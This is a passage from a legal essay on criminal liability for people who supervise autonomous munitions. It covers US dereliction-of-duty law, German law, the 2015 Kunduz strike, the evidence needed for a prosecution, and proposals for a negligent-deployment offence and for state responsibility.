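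A separate offence for officials who approve a weapon after a plainly inadequate review would be more honest than pretending that the official commanded the weapon or that the weapon committed a crime. Legislators could then decide how careless an official must be to be convicted and set a penalty to match. The commander would remain responsible for choices made in the field, such as where to send the munitions and how many to assign to one tired soldier.

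## Neglect of duty under national law, and how it is proved

An officer who assigns one tired soldier to supervise ten autonomous munitions may have committed no international crime, but an American officer could still face a court martial for it, as could the soldier if he fell asleep. US military law punishes neglect of duty whether or not the person knew that anyone was in danger. The sentences are much shorter than those for war crimes, and the prosecutor has much less to prove.

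### Dereliction of duty in the United States

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the American armed forces, covers dereliction of duty. According to the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, a US Department of Defense handbook, the prosecutor must prove that the accused had certain duties, knew or reasonably should have known of them, and failed to perform them. The failure can be wilful, negligent or due to "culpable inefficiency", which means inefficiency without a reasonable excuse.

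A supervisor who deliberately skips a scheduled check is wilfully derelict, and one who misses it while chatting is negligent, because a reasonably prudent person in the same position would have taken more care. If the neglect results in a death, the maximum sentence rises, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the supervisor meant to hurt anyone.

| Offence | Maximum confinement | Most severe discharge |
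|---|---|---|
| Negligent dereliction | 3 months | None |
| Negligent dereliction resulting in death or grievous bodily harm | 18 months | Bad-conduct |
| Wilful dereliction | 6 months | Bad-conduct |
| Wilful dereliction resulting in death or grievous bodily harm | 2 years | Dishonourable |
| Leaving a guard or watch without authority | 3 months | None |
| Negligent homicide | 3 years | Dishonourable |

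Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 92*, a law firm's guide, gives the same maximum sentences for negligent dereliction under the manual's 2024 edition. In *United States v. Blanks* (2018), the highest American military court rejected a defendant's argument that negligence was no longer enough for a conviction, holding that military law had recognised negligent dereliction since the code began.

Article 92 fits the supervisor of a machine well because the neglected duty doesn't have to concern another person. The duty can come from a treaty, a regulation, an order, a standard operating procedure or a custom of the service, so a written procedure to check the valley every six minutes would be enough to create one. The basic offence also doesn't require a death. A supervisor who stops checking has committed it even if the munitions detect no targets all afternoon, and the prosecutor doesn't have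 to prove that an abort command would have worked.

Clear orders matter even more. The supervisor at the depot who was sure the munition would turn away is innocent of a war crime, but still committed another offence under Article 92 by failing to obey the order to abort, which made no exception for people who trusted the software.

For the separate offence of wilfully disobeying a superior officer, an instruction to "obey the law" or do one's duty is too vague to count as an order. Telling a supervisor to keep an eye on things would probably be too vague as well. A charge of dereliction could still succeed if training or operating manuals showed what a careful supervisor does. For example, the Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette From MSF*, training material based on a 2015 airstrike, teaches that forces should cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is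 not military.

The manual also excuses people who try and fail. A recruit who practises earnestly but can't shoot well enough to qualify with a rifle is not derelict, because the failure is due to ineptitude. A supervisor who watched the screen for four hours and missed one bus has a similar defence, given how often attentive people miss rare events. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a supervisor who skipped a check, silenced an alarm or left their post. A supervisor who went for coffee, for example, could be charged with leaving a watch without authority.

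Another article punishes sentinels and lookouts who sleep on post, and allows the death penalty in wartime. The crew of an air-defence gun might count as lookouts because they watch for an approaching enemy, but someone supervising a munition that searches for targets probably would not.

The officer who assigned the ten munitions can also be derelict if regulations or common practice required a safer workload. Unlike command responsibility, Article 92 doesn't require a crime by a subordinate, so the officer can be guilty even if the exhausted supervisor is innocent.

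### Negligent homicide and the German duty of supervision

Negligent homicide under American military law covers deaths that result from an "act or failure to act". A prosecutor can therefore charge a supervisor's inaction without arguing that it amounts to launching an attack. Simple negligence is enough, but the failure must have caused the death, which again raises the question of whether the abort would have worked. The killing must also have been unlawful, and the conduct must have harmed good order and discipline or brought discredit on the armed forces.

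Unlawfulness is the harder element to prove in war. If the depot had held missiles instead of tents, the strike might have been lawful, and a sleeping supervisor might be guilty of dereliction but not of homicide.

A civilian case shows how negligence law can treat someone who supervises a machine. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian. Investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was allegedly streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but decided not to charge Uber, which had designed her job. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

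Section 14 of Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law makes violation of the duty of supervision an offence. It applies to commanders who intentionally or negligently fail to supervise a subordinate properly. The maximum sentence is five years for an intentional failure and three for a negligent one. *Accountability in Autonomous Combat* (Vuletić, 2025) explains that German and Croatian law treat negligent command responsibility as less serious than the intentional kind, whereas international criminal law does not make this distinction.

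Despite its name, the German offence doesn't cover the supervisor of a machine. It requires that a subordinate committed a crime under the same code, and that the commander could have foreseen and prevented it. A munition can't commit a crime, and Germany's constitution doesn't let judges extend an offence by analogy. A commander who neglects to oversee a human supervisor is also not liable under it if that supervisor merely fell asleep.

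Ordinary German homicide law is more useful. Negligent killing carries up to five years in prison, and the general clause on omissions can extend the offence to supervisors who fail to act. IHL limits this liability too. In 2010 German federal prosecutors closed a case against Colonel Georg Klein, who had ordered an airstrike in Afghanistan that killed many civilians. They accepted that he had believed only insurgents were present, and concluded that because the attack was lawful under IHL, it could not be punished as ordinary homicide.

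### The Kunduz hospital strike

As of 2025, Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution involving an autonomous weapon, so the best guide to practice is what armies do after mistakes with ordinary weapons. The American attack on the hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015 is well documented. The weapon was an AC-130U gunship, an aircraft whose crew chose the target and fired the guns themselves.

The aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops in combat. Its crew had little more than a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates, and expected to receive the rest on the way. Afghan forces wanted support against a building they believed insurgents held. The crew mistook the hospital, about 400 metres away, for that building because it roughly matched the description. No American could see the intended target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*.

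The crew began firing at about 2.08 a.m. CENTCOM's *Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike* reports that people began warning American officials at about 2.19. The warnings passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground understood what the aircraft was hitting and stopped it at about 2.38. Although a human crew operated the guns throughout, it took about 19 minutes from the first warning to stop the attack.

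The official inquiry interviewed more than 65 witnesses. According to a press release from CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region, the inquiry blamed human error, made worse by fatigue and by failures of procedure and equipment. Nobody involved knew the building was a hospital, but the commander of US forces in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.

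The inquiry identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might deserve punishment. Their superiors removed one officer from command, issued reprimands, ordered counselling and retraining, and sent five people out of Afghanistan. Boards reviewed whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification. None of the 16 faced criminal charges, according to DW's *US military*.

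CENTCOM said it did not call the attack a war crime because the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why nobody was charged with negligent dereliction, which requires no intent. The charge was available, since an official update to the manual from June 2015, four months before the attack, already set a maximum of 18 months for negligent dereliction resulting in death. The inquiry had also found it "unreasonable" for the commanders on the ground and in the air to believe that either building was a lawful target.

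One plausible reason for the decision is that each person had contributed only part of the mistake. The early take-off and failed equipment would also have given any defence lawyer a good argument. A reprimand requires less proof than a conviction, and American commanders had wide discretion over which to seek. According to the *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the general who reviewed the inquiry rejected some of its findings because they concerned "matters unrelated to the proximate cause of the strike".

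Christopher Stokes, general director of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which operated the hospital, said the errors showed "gross negligence" (Common Dreams, 2015). MSF asked for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body. The commission offered to investigate but did not get the required consent from the governments involved.

Kunduz therefore shows the main weakness of military offences of neglect. The law covers the conduct, but the armed force decides whether to apply it to its own members. The same inquiry did lead to practical changes. More than 9,000 personnel received extra training, and aircraft now take off with the list of protected sites already on board, so crews depend less on messages sent in flight.

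### The records a prosecutor needs

If prosecutors charge the sleeping supervisor at the depot with negligent dereliction resulting in death, they need to reconstruct about 20 seconds using data from several machines and the memory of at least one person.

| What they have to establish | Where to look |
|---|---|
| What the munition detected | Sensor recordings and the software's classifications, with times |
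| What the screen displayed | A recording of the display, including labels and any delay |
| Whether the supervisor noticed | Acknowledged alerts, button presses, voice recordings, a camera facing the console |
| Whether an abort would have worked | Records of the communications link and the munition's position and speed |
| What the supervisor had to do | Orders, procedures, the duty roster, training records |
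| Whether the task was manageable | Number of weapons and alerts, hours on duty, earlier complaints |

A camera filming the supervisor at the console may be the most useful of these, because a recording of the display proves only that the bus was visible, not that the supervisor looked at it. In the Uber case, police had video of the driver's face and records from the streaming service. Soldiers may dislike being filmed for a whole watch, but the video would also clear a supervisor who had been looking at the right place.

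Small errors in timing can decide the case. The supervisor at the depot had only about two seconds to spare, so if the video reached the screen three seconds late, nobody could have saved the passengers. If the clocks on the munition and the console differed by three seconds and no one can tell which was right, it is also uncertain whether the supervisor could have acted in time. Armed forces should therefore synchronise the clocks and measure the video delay before a mission, because it may be impossible to do so afterwards.

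Much of the evidence may not survive. A munition destroys its own memory when it explodes, so investigators have only the data it transmitted, and jamming may have blocked that. Consoles may overwrite old recordings. Engineers may update the software on the remaining munitions within days, which is sensible for safety but makes the error harder to reproduce unless someone has kept the old version.

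Secrecy is a problem even when records exist. Much of the evidence in the Kunduz inquiry was classified. Geographical Imaginations' *Killing over Kunduz* complains that officials repeatedly removed times from the published report and withheld radio transcripts. Some redactions protected individuals or active units, but without times an outsider can't work out who could have stopped the attack. A court can examine secret evidence behind closed doors, but victims' families usually can't see it, and a defendant needs to see it as much as the prosecutor does.

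Bo and colleagues point out that opaque and unpredictable software makes it harder to collect and assess evidence, while digital logs and audits could make it easier to trace an error to a person. They add that nobody yet understands the overall effect well. Opacity matters less in a case against a supervisor, because the prosecutor has to show what was on the screen and what the supervisor did about it, and can often do so without knowing why the software misidentified a bus as a lorry. The reason for the software's error becomes crucial when the accused is a developer, or a supervisor who says that the software had always been reliable.

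### The duty to investigate

States need to ensure that these records are kept, because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them to trial, and to suppress other violations. The conventions date from 1949 and don't mention data logs. But a state that fields a weapon with no usable record of its attacks will often be unable to tell a crime from a malfunction, and it is hard to see how it could then meet these obligations.

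Bo and colleagues recommend that states identify technical features that affect whether investigators can trace responsibility to people. These features could help states decide which autonomous weapons to ban and which to regulate. Bo and colleagues also want governments to share more about how they investigate harmful incidents, since much of this investigation happens inside national armed forces.

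Human rights law may add to a state's duty to investigate. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had to investigate the deaths from Colonel Klein's airstrike effectively, and found that it had done so. The duty concerns the quality of the investigation, so a state can fulfil it without prosecuting anyone.

An investigation should start before anyone knows whether there was a crime. The unit needs to copy the logs, keep the software version and settings, and record the supervisor's account soon after the event. Someone outside the chain of command should hold a copy, because the officer who organised the watch may become a suspect.

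### A new offence of negligent deployment

Vuletić, a Croatian professor of criminal law, wants a new international offence called Negligent Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems. It would cover programmers, manufacturers, distributors, commanders and operators whose negligence leads to unlawful harm or creates a substantial risk of it. Companies could be guilty as well as individuals.

He proposes that courts ask whether the accused knew, or should have known, the weapon's limits and risks, and whether they took reasonable precautions such as testing, human oversight or a means of shutting it down. Courts would then look at how the accused responded to signs of trouble after deployment, including any failure to intervene or deactivate the weapon. In his example, a commander knows that a drone struggles to tell civilians from fighters in some places, deploys it without extra safeguards,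 and does nothing when it starts to behave erratically.

The penalties would include prison, fines and a ban on working with such weapons. Vuletić's list does not include a maximum sentence. Companies would face fines and limits on their operations, and victims could claim damages. An accused person who had taken all reasonable steps would have a defence, and there would be a limited exception for emergencies.

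The last part of the test fits a supervisor's job better than any existing war crime does. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that the unpredictability of modern AI lets users stay ignorant of the risks to civilians even after an earlier incident has killed some. Vuletić's test addresses this concern because ignoring the earlier incident would itself be evidence of guilt.

But the proposal is unclear about the state of mind it requires. Vuletić calls the offence negligent, yet says the test would reveal "knowledge or recklessness", and he treats missing safeguards as a sign of reckless disregard. Legislators would have to choose a standard, because a sleeping supervisor may be negligent but is not reckless.

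They would also have to define the duty to intervene. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, describes proposals that range from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks to direct control "at all times". Winter prefers the strict end of that range. That may be defensible as a rule for designing weapons, but as a criminal standard it would turn ordinary people who can't stay alert for four hours into offenders.

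Vuletić would put the offence in the Rome Statute or a separate treaty, and expects resistance from states that want to keep the present requirement of intent. National parliaments could act sooner, starting with the people who supervise and deploy the weapons, for whom the offence of dereliction of duty already provides a model. They could deal with manufacturers separately.

Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and thinks nobody should be criminally liable when that happens. Crootof would instead hold the state that used the weapon responsible for the harm, much as a company can be liable for an industrial accident.

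| | Vuletić | Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Individuals and companies | The state |
| Individual fault | At least negligence | Not required |
| Consequence | Prison, fines, bans and damages | Responsibility for the harm |
| The sleeping supervisor | Could be guilty | Not criminally liable |

Crootof's proposal is probably better for the families at the depot, since they wouldn't have to prove what one soldier was looking at. But it gives a supervisor less reason to stay awake. A state can adopt both proposals by compensating the families and court-martialing the supervisor for dereliction. Crootof's objection to punishing people who did nothing wilful is strongest against calling them war criminals, and much weaker against a three-month sentence for abandoning a watch.

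### Whether fear of prosecution would do harm

Vuletić worries most that the threat of prosecution could drive skilled engineers away from military work and slow innovation. His defence for people who took all reasonable steps should reassure most of them, because an engineer who documents the tests and reports the failures has little to fear from prosecution.

Supervisors might also abort lawful attacks to protect themselves from prosecution. In the earlier missile-defence example, a supervisor should intervene when the chance of a wrongful strike passes 50%. If fear of prison makes a wrongful strike feel four times as bad, the supervisor will intervene at 20%, and some of those aborts will let a real missile through.

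One reply is that a supervisor can also breach a duty by intervening, as when an air-defence supervisor ignores an order not to interfere with interceptors. If the threatened punishment is the same for wrongly intervening as for wrongly failing to intervene, the threshold returns to 50%. In practice it won't be quite the same. A burned bus leads to an inquiry, but a rocket launcher that escapes because of a nervous supervisor may go unnoticed.

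How much this matters depends on the weapon. In the valley, the same fear would lower the threshold from about 5% to about 1%. The crew would lose some launchers and waste some fuel, which is acceptable because it would protect more refugees. In missile defence, the commander should give narrow written orders on when to abort, and the law should protect anyone who follows them in good faith.

A supervisor who fears a court martial may also hide mistakes, such as almost failing to notice a bus, and the next crew then won't learn from them. Air forces often deal with this by holding two separate inquiries, a legal one and a confidential safety one whose witness statements prosecutors can't use. Units with autonomous weapons could do the same, as long as both inquiries have access to the original logs.
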